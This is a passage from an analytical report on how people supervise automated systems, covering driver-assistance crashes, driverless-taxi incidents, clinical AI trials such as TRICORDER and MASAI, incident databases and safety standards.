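Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not keep reactivating. These are ordinary engineering fixes, so one could argue that the problem was mainly bad component design. But Boeing accepted the single sensor partly because its safety assessment counted on the pilots to correct a false activation. A test of the original code would have shown that MCAS responded to a high reading as specified, but not whether a crew could work out what was happening in time.

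### Ford BlueCruise and driver monitoring

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, provided they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that the drivers or the cars had braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

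Above 65 mph, the cars' adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because, at long range, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The separate emergency braking system had no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react in these conditions. Like Uber, Ford had limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to deal with the hazards that the system would not brake for. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, yet the owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

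Ford used *driver monitoring* to check that the driver was paying attention. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes, and the system gave a warning if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver, who was following directions to a charging station, looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The system rated him as attentive, although he had looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 without receiving a warning, despite having their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

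The system detected two of this driver's longer glances away and issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In total, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The European car-rating programme Euro NCAP looks for monitoring that also detects when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, a threshold he exceeded.

The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. According to the monitoring system, she looked at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators asked another driver to look at a phone held in the same place, the system classified the driver as looking at the road.

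Better monitoring would fix these two faults, but it would not catch every driver who has stopped supervising, such as those on the test track who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. According to CBT News, the NTSB's board concluded that the two Ford crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

The NTSB attributes the distraction in both crashes to over-reliance on the automation. For San Antonio, the recordings show where the driver was looking but not why, and NTSB investigators did not interview him. People also look at navigation screens when they are steering for themselves. The report cites studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems spent more time on other activities and looked away for longer. These studies make over-reliance a likely explanation for this driver's behaviour, but they do not show that he would have watched the road without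 the automation.

### Tesla, comma.ai and the crash in Katy

Drivers also need to know when the car's cameras can no longer detect hazards reliably. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in March to examine whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, that may be linked to the problem, and six more crashes under review. According to a passage quoted by Electrek, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" in the crashes NHTSA examined.

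NHTSA is also examining a change Tesla made in 2024, when it turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Electrek. The report lists glare, fog and airborne dust among the conditions in the crashes. A software test could confirm that the yellow alert appears when it should, but Tesla or the regulator would have to test drivers to learn whether they notice a silent alert while looking into fog.

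NHTSA has not yet found a defect. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, refers only to a "potential failure". An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and a recall here could cover 3.2 million cars.

Outsiders know even less about two other fatal crashes, in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped from its crash reports, so nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether the software, the driver or something else was responsible.

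In September 2026, NHTSA also began investigating openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to other manufacturers' cars by fitting a device with its own cameras and screen. The human-AI interface is therefore split between two companies, with comma.ai designing the driver monitoring and many of the alerts, and the carmaker designing the brakes, the steering and the rest of the dashboard. A carmaker's tests of its own driver assistance will not show how drivers behave with another company's. The investigation is too recent to show whether this division has contributed to any crash.

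The crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows the risk of blaming automation too quickly. A Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street at more than 70 mph, broke through the wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

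The two accounts may be compatible. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator can override the automation's control of speed without switching the feature off. If the driver thought the car was still managing its speed and would brake for obstacles, this was mode confusion. But a record of the pedal cannot establish what he believed. He might instead have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, as people sometimes do in cars with no automation, or given police a wrong account. The published findings do not favour mode confusion over these explanations. To test for mode confusion, investigators would need to know what the screen displayed, how the driver used the pedals beforehand and what he expected the car to do.

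Mode confusion fits another Tesla crash better. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes how Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, bent down to pick up his phone, believing the system was engaged. It was not, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. Shanahan described the mistaken belief himself and accepted responsibility, but the Katy crash shows why investigators should check such an account against the car's data.

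### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Removing the driver removes someone who can notice what the sensors miss, even though it seems to solve the problem of inattentive supervision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as programmed, and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

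Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. The taxi began to pull over by itself within seconds, so a remote employee would have had very little time to intervene. Cruise had given the car a rule for leaving the traffic lane after a collision, but no reliable way to detect a person underneath.

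Regulators also lacked the accurate feedback they needed from Cruise to make sound decisions about its fleet. Cruise employees played a video of the crash to officials but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and in 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with federal authorities.

Cruise's cars also depended on people in ordinary operation. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers for each car, and that staff assisted a car every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive said that cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise's staffing ratio can't be compared directly with Waymo's figure of one helper on duty for about 43 cars, because Cruise's includes other operations staff, while Waymo's covers only the remote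 helpers on duty at one time.

In Waymo's school bus incident in Austin, the car correctly stopped, then drove on because a remote helper gave it a wrong answer. This was almost the reverse of the Cruise crash. To determine the cause, NTSB investigators would need to know what the helper could see, how long the helper had to answer, and why the system followed the advice when its own sensors had led it to stop.

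A better camera view might have helped in Austin, but not if the helper was rushing through a queue of requests. Waymo could also require a second opinion before a car passes a school bus that the car's software has classified as loading children. This would reduce the danger from one wrong answer but keep the car stationary for longer, which is also hazardous on a fast road.

These accident reports do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones, because they leave out the miles on which nothing went wrong. Waymo's researchers included those miles in a 2025 comparison. They reported that, over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The comparison comes from the company itself. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have accidents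 that begin in its communication with remote staff.

### The moral crumple zone

Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber over the death in Tempe. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe operator did not choose the delay before braking, disable the Volvo's own system or remove the second employee. Uber had also assigned her the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered close to impossible.

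There is still a strong case for holding the Uber operator responsible. She could stop the car at any moment by braking, and watching the road was the main part of her job. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and prohibited phones. A show was streaming throughout the trip, so her attention did not simply drift after a long quiet period. If the law excused operators whenever their employers had designed the job badly, pedestrians would have less protection from operators who ignored the road. The same reasoning applies to drunk drivers, whatever automation they use. According to Particle News, the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash faces a homicide case for driving under the influence.

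Elish's concept fits the operator only in part, because she had more control than the term suggests, but it fits the overall outcome better. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal punishment. Punishing her might deter other operators from watching television, but it could not restore the second employee or the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber restored both after the crash and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

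An accident report is also a poor guide to guilt. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. Its "probable cause" is a judgment about how to prevent the next accident, and a court must decide separately what a person or company owed to others. Elish's concept can mislead if people expect every operator to be a scapegoat. In Katy, suspicion first fell on the software because of the driver's statement, but the data then indicated that he had pressed the accelerator.

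### Few cases and uncounted rescues

Accident investigations provide the best evidence of how a technical design, a tired or distracted person and a management decision can combine to cause a death. No experiment would have revealed that Uber's managers rarely watched its videos. But investigators mostly study accidents that were severe or drew public attention. According to Condon, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. These figures do not give the risk per mile, because they omit the miles driven and the less serious crashes that nobody investigated.

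Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is a far higher rate than the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles. But calculating Uber's risk from this route alone would be misleading, because the route is in the report only as the site of a death. Even for Uber's whole programme, a single death would give a very uncertain rate.

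Manufacturers can also be unaware of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum. The module that should have recorded BlueCruise's operation held no data about the crash. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably does not show the full extent of crashes involving Level 2 systems, or the factors that contribute to them.

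Hindsight affects how people read the cases that investigators reconstruct. In the Tempe timeline, 5.6 seconds looks like plenty of time because the reader knows that the unknown object is a woman. The NTSB partly corrects for this by accepting that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her at first, because the car was still coming out of a curve. It also considers the time available from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road ahead was straight. Hindsight is harder to correct for in judgments about management. Removing the second employee looks reckless after a death, but nobody investigates the many companies that combine two jobs without causing a death.

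The largest gap in accident investigations is the accidents that people prevented. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had the same fault on its previous flight. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Investigators know about this rescue only because the next flight crashed. The earlier crew's report left out important details, so the next crew did not know how the problem had been solved.

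Uber had a partial record of such rescues. When an operator took over from the driving system, the tablet displayed two icons, and the operator was supposed to press the one marked "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous. Uber could have checked these entries against video, counted how often its operators prevented a collision, and compared periods with one person in the car to periods with two.

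## Clinical AI in use: trials, incident reports and interviews

Randomised trials in ordinary clinics are the best evidence of how an AI component affects patients. The researchers follow every patient, whatever the staff do with the AI, so the trials include errors that people caught and equipment that nobody switched on. Accident investigations leave these out.

### An AI stethoscope in London practices

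In the UK, more than 70% of people with heart failure are diagnosed only after an emergency hospital admission. The TRICORDER trial tested whether an AI stethoscope would help general practitioners find it sooner. The clinician holds the device against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then produce yes-or-no results for weak pumping (a common form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes) and valve disease.

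In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. They gave stethoscopes and training to 96 practices, and the other 109 carried on as usual. They counted new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, including those never examined with the device. The rate in the practices with stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device did not shift diagnoses from hospitals to the community either, and Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant increase in diagnoses of the other two conditions.

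The trial was large enough for this result to be informative. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 22% increase in diagnoses, and the interval rules out an increase of more than about 2%.

Clinicians rarely used the device. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each over the year. The British Heart Foundation, one of the trial's funders, reports in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or were using them infrequently. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) gives the same figure.

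Before they could make a 15-second recording, clinicians had to install an app on their own phones, log in, and pair the phone with every stethoscope in the practice, according to the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025). They received one training session. The protocol listed a link to the practice's electronic records only as a possible remedy if use was low. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps and did not fit well with their record systems.

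Positive results also created work, and two-thirds of the people the AI flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. Doctors left the device unused, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. False alarms may have contributed, though the clinicians mainly cited workflow. All three algorithms had regulatory approval, but an accuracy test could not have revealed that doctors would not use the device.

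### The patients whom doctors chose to examine

Newspapers initially reported the trial as a success. Their figures came from a second analysis, which compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients in the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (95% interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

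The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is not randomised. The researchers randomly assigned the device to practices, but doctors chose which patients to use it on. The comparison patients had seen a clinician in person at least once, but not necessarily for a stethoscope examination. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records.

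An invented example shows how much the doctors' choice of whom to examine can matter. Suppose the AI has no effect on diagnosis, and a doctor who sees 1,000 patients in a year uses the device only on the 100 who worry her. Ten of those 100 are diagnosed with heart failure, as are nine of the other 900. The diagnosis rate is 10% among the examined patients, compared with 1.9% among all patients at an identical practice without the device. The device therefore appears to increase the diagnosis rate about fivefold. Matching patients by age and medical history narrows this gap, but a doctor's worry about a patient's breathing may not be in the record.

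The result for whole practices gives another reason for doubt. The protocol cites a rate of five new heart failure cases per 1,000 European adults a year. At that rate, about 64 of the 12,725 examined patients would have received a diagnosis anyway. If the stethoscope multiplied this by 2.33, it added about 85 diagnoses. Medcalf reports that the practices with stethoscopes recorded 1,342 new cases, so the device would have raised their total by nearly 7%, well above the 2% that the randomised comparison allows. Patients with symptoms should have a higher rate than the average adult, which makes the mismatch worse.

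This rough calculation suggests that much of the 2.33 reflects the doctors' choice of patients. An effect near the bottom of the interval would fit, since multiplying by 1.28 adds only about 18 diagnoses. Imperial College London, which led the trial, concluded that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its impact. But the randomised evidence is equally compatible with the device helping only a little even if everyone had used it.

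### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

Unlike the stethoscope, which added a task to a short appointment, AI reduced radiologists' work in Swedish breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

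The most important test of such a change is the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the condition the researchers had set beforehand for accepting AI-supported screening.

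The trial's press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes this as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval is also compatible with no reduction, so it is safer to conclude that radiologists' reading workload fell by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers.

Radiologists in the AI group detected 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But although the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening, it had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been detected at the next screening, so finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment would have been unnecessary.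 The trial does not yet show how many there were of each.

MASAI's design addressed workload directly but over-reliance only in part, by keeping a second reader for the images most likely to show cancer. A radiologist who knows that an image needs only one reader also knows that the AI scored it 9 or lower, and no colleague will check it. In the eye-tracking experiment, NHS readers using the AI found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they had found unaided.

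The trial measured the overall result, not how often Swedish radiologists made this mistake. Any tumours they overlooked because of a low score were too few to outweigh those the AI helped them find. This answers the question the reader experiments left open, at least for one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Other countries need their own trials. The UK's trial, EDITH, is about to start recruiting, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

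### Alerts after the radiologist's own reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) addresses reliance on AI more directly. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at German screening centres. The study was observational, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

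In this system, the radiologist first reads the image without any marks. If the radiologist judges it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, in fewer than 1% of examinations. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

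This is cognitive forcing, which did not help the physicians in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment. One difference is that the German software interrupts only when its result strongly contradicts a normal reading, so each alert gives the radiologist a specific reason to look again. The German software was also working properly, unlike the AI in Schlicker's experiment.

The same software does the opposite with reassuring results, tagging about six in ten examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opens the image. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a tag or an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls.

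The tag may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI considered normal. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, or 16 more. Errors of omission would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, the alerts led to many more diagnoses than that.

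The way the radiologists made that choice nearly spoiled the study. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four views of the breasts at once and colleagues using other software could not easily see notes made in it. As a result, many of the most suspicious images were read in software that could not show the alert. The AI rated 3,140 examinations in the comparison group as highly suspicious, but no alert could appear if the radiologists judged them normal. The missing zoom function had therefore helped determine which women could benefit from the AI, and the researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this.

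Another way to prevent the AI from influencing a radiologist is to hide its result completely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had judged it normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that in that study, an AI and one radiologist found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, with fewer recalls. Hiding the result keeps the human reading independent, but someone must still settle the disagreements, and the AI's result can influence people during that discussion.

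### Colonoscopy without the AI

Trials like MASAI measure performance while the AI is working. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who had become used to an AI performed without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and an AI can highlight possible ones on the video. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

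The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

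This looks like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Sánchez objects that the season also changed between the periods, the patients may have been different, and detection might have been falling anyway. The doctors' results were still worse after the researchers adjusted for recorded patient and procedure characteristics, but that adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. A stronger study would also have tracked detection over the same months at similar centres that did not introduce AI.

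Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully, rather than lost skill, because they had got used to the software drawing their attention to possible growths. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a growth after more than 2,000 procedures. If only their habits changed, they might recover as soon as someone points it out, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill. Researchers could test this by showing the doctors recorded videos and asking them to find every growth. Doctors whose ability is intact should do as well as before when searching deliberately.

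The finding matters most to hospitals that use AI for only some procedures, or whose AI stops working. It does not show that patients are worse off overall, because the extra adenomas found with AI may outnumber the additional ones doctors miss without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found higher detection with AI, but more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this benefit.

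### A sepsis model and its alerts

An AI that monitors every patient in a hospital can create work even when it is right. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic health record software many American hospitals use. The model repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold that the hospital could set.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the tested threshold, it would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Patients had sepsis in 843 of those stays, about one in eight, and the model missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis.

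Many of the 843 patients gained nothing from the alert because their doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whom the alert might have helped them treat sooner. This ratio depends on what doctors already know, which sensitivity and specificity do not measure. Wong and colleagues did not observe how staff responded, so their study measures the burden of alerts but not how that burden affected staff's attention. Epic later overhauled the model.

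### TruDi: allegations, reports and findings

Trials are too small and too few to detect rare injuries, so regulators also collect reports of things that go wrong. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where they are working inside a patient's sinuses, which lie close to the brain and major arteries. Its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. Reuters investigated the system in February 2026, and *When the Safeguard Fails*, by the blogger rawveg, summarises the findings.

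Some of the evidence consists of allegations. Court filings describe two patients in Texas who had strokes after artery injuries during sinus operations with TruDi. One of the patients alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. To test this claim, a court would need to know what the screen displayed, whether it was wrong, and whether the surgeon relied on it. Surgeons occasionally injured arteries in this kind of operation before AI was used in it.

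There are more adverse-event reports, but they are no more conclusive. Before AI was added to TruDi, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the following four years, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten injuries. This more than tenfold rise is a good reason to investigate, but the counts are not adjusted for the number of operations. If surgeons used the system ten times as often, that would explain most of the rise without any change in safety. Lawsuits and news stories also encourage people to report, and a report about TruDi may concern a part unrelated to the AI.

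Neither kind of evidence is a finding that the AI caused an injury. A recall is firmer evidence, because a company or regulator has concluded that a product needs correcting. According to rawveg, Reuters counted 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices, 43% of them within a year of approval. A recall identifies a fault in a product but doesn't necessarily show what a clinician saw or did.

### Why incident databases leave out the interface

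Incident databases are designed around products that break. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and individual clinicians may report voluntarily. The reporter has to suspect that the device contributed to the incident. In the invented breast clinic, nobody would have reason to suspect the device, because the missed tumour would probably look like an ordinary human error.

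A clinician who did suspect the AI might not have the evidence. A useful report would include what the AI displayed, whether the clinician saw it before forming a view, how long the clinician took, and what happened next. A patient's record usually contains only the final decision, whereas the car in the San Antonio crash had recorded its driver's glances to a tenth of a second. Clinicians also have little incentive to report that they followed a machine without checking, because they may be blamed.

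Hospitals could collect much of this information routinely, as the German screening software shows. The software recorded when the AI classified an examination as highly suspicious, whether an alert appeared, whether the radiologist accepted it, and how long the reading took. These records made it possible to count the cancers that radiologists found after an alert, and they would also help an investigator reconstruct how a cancer was missed.

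Better incident forms would still miss the harm that occurs when people ignore an AI tool. For example, a database of device incidents would not include a patient whose heart failure went undetected while an AI stethoscope lay unused in the consulting room.

### What people expect of AI in intensive care

Interviews can reveal assumptions before a device reaches patients. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 2019 about an imagined AI infusion pump, similar to the one in the University of York's hazard analyses. The interviewees were four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators.

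Their scenario involved a patient who needs insulin. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and adjusts it as blood sugar changes. In the automated version, the pump programs itself from barcodes and prompts the nurse to intervene only when something known about the patient, such as treatment with steroids, makes the standard plan unlikely to work. In the autonomous version, the pump also measures blood sugar continuously and changes the dose within set limits.

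People in every group thought AI could reduce mistakes by tired or distracted staff. Sujan and colleagues call the general assumption behind this view overly simplistic, given the history of automation in other industries. In their own scenario, for example, a nurse who no longer handles routine cases would have less recent practice at adjusting insulin when called in for unusual ones.

One patient said that many people would accept a new technology because the NHS had approved it. If so, a hospital should not count on patients to question a pump that seems to be behaving oddly. The interviews cannot show how common this attitude is or what patients would do beside a real pump, but they give analysts a specific assumption to test.

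*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) compared the views of 19 data scientists and 61 intensive care clinicians on six tasks. The data scientists answered the same survey three times, seeing the group's earlier answers and reasons before each repeat, until they largely agreed. The researchers interviewed the clinicians separately.

| Task | Arrangement the data scientists preferred | Final agreement |
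|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | AI works alone, with people as troubleshooters | 72.7% |
| Documenting clinical information | AI does the work, and people make it more reliable | 90.1% |
| Analysing medical data | AI does the work, and people make it more reliable | 100% |
| Prescribing | People do the work with help from AI | 90.1% |
| Diagnosis | People do the work with help from AI | 90.1% |
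| Interacting with patients | AI adds nothing significant | 90.1% |

The clinicians favoured broadly the same division. The percentages need some caution, because 72.7% is 8 out of 11 and cannot be a share of 19 people. The survey was also designed to produce agreement, but it produced none on whether AI *should* assist with diagnosis, which 53% of the data scientists supported and 47% opposed.

Experience with Epic's model, itself a monitoring system, counts against the preference for automating monitoring. A missed case of sepsis can kill, and false alarms take staff away from other patients, although one data scientist argued that if automated monitoring failed at times, "it's not that patients will die from this." The "troubleshooters" in the first row would be fallbacks, and their work would depend on how often the system alerts them and how often those alerts are correct.

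Bienefeld and colleagues also propose that clinicians should carry full responsibility only for an AI that they can understand, predict and control. If they cannot, and the AI is less reliable than people, the hospital should either not use it for the task or make someone else accountable. If the AI is at least as reliable as people, the hospital should consider letting it work alone. This rule would keep clinicians from becoming moral crumple zones, but a hospital can apply the rule only if it knows how reliable the AI is on its own patients.

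### Oversight after launch

A hospital can find this out only by continuing to check the AI after it goes into use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch.

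Yesil's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. A hospital may have had oversight that a study did not report, especially if the study was about building the model. Twelve studies are also a small sample of the AI in use. The finding does show that published accounts give hospitals few examples of oversight to follow.

The larger studies did some monitoring. Vara tracked its software's predictions during the German study, and the TRICORDER team planned to send each practice a report every six months on how many patients the AI had flagged and how many of those the practice had referred. Neither measure shows whether clinicians are still checking the AI's output carefully. A hospital could monitor this by tracking how often clinicians reject the output and how long they take. Rejections could fall because the AI has improved or because staff have stopped checking, so the hospital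 would also have to compare a sample of decisions with confirmed diagnoses, including cases in which the AI raised no alert.

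## What standards and regulators require of the human part

A hospital that monitors its AI after launch may find that its clinicians catch fewer errors than the manufacturer assumed. The standards and laws that apply to the product determine whether the manufacturer had to justify that assumption. Many engineering standards are voluntary, but regulators such as the FDA accept compliance with some of them as evidence of safety. Some standards let a manufacturer rely on a person to prevent harm, while others require evidence about what people do.

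### Credit for a person's reactions

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, quantifies drivers' ability to prevent harm. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often drivers are in situations where it could cause harm, and by its *controllability*, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm by reacting in time. Together, the ratings determine how rigorously engineers must work, from level A to level D, the strictest. A potentially fatal fault in everyday driving requires level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, level C if at least 90% could, and level B if at least 99% could.

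An annex to the standard describes a test that can support the 90% rating if all 20 drivers avoid the harm. That result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers would avoid it. The annex gives roughly this figure but still allows the test.

IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers must develop and maintain medical software. In the version amended in 2015, software that could contribute to a death belongs in class C, which has the strictest requirements. But a manufacturer can choose a lower class if controls outside the software, which can include "health care procedures", make the risk acceptable. The maker of the invented breast-screening model could therefore argue that a radiologist reads every image, and then document the software less thoroughly. If radiologists rely on the model more than the manufacturer expects, the human check will be weaker than the manufacturer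 assumed, and the software will also have had less assurance.

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device regulation under a 2016 law, provided that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on it. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the breast-screening model would still need clearance. The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but the experiments on automation bias show that they often accept wrong advice they could have checked.

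### Foreseeable misuse and tests with users

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. They must also verify that each risk control works. A manufacturer that lists clinician review as a control in its risk file therefore needs evidence that the review catches errors.

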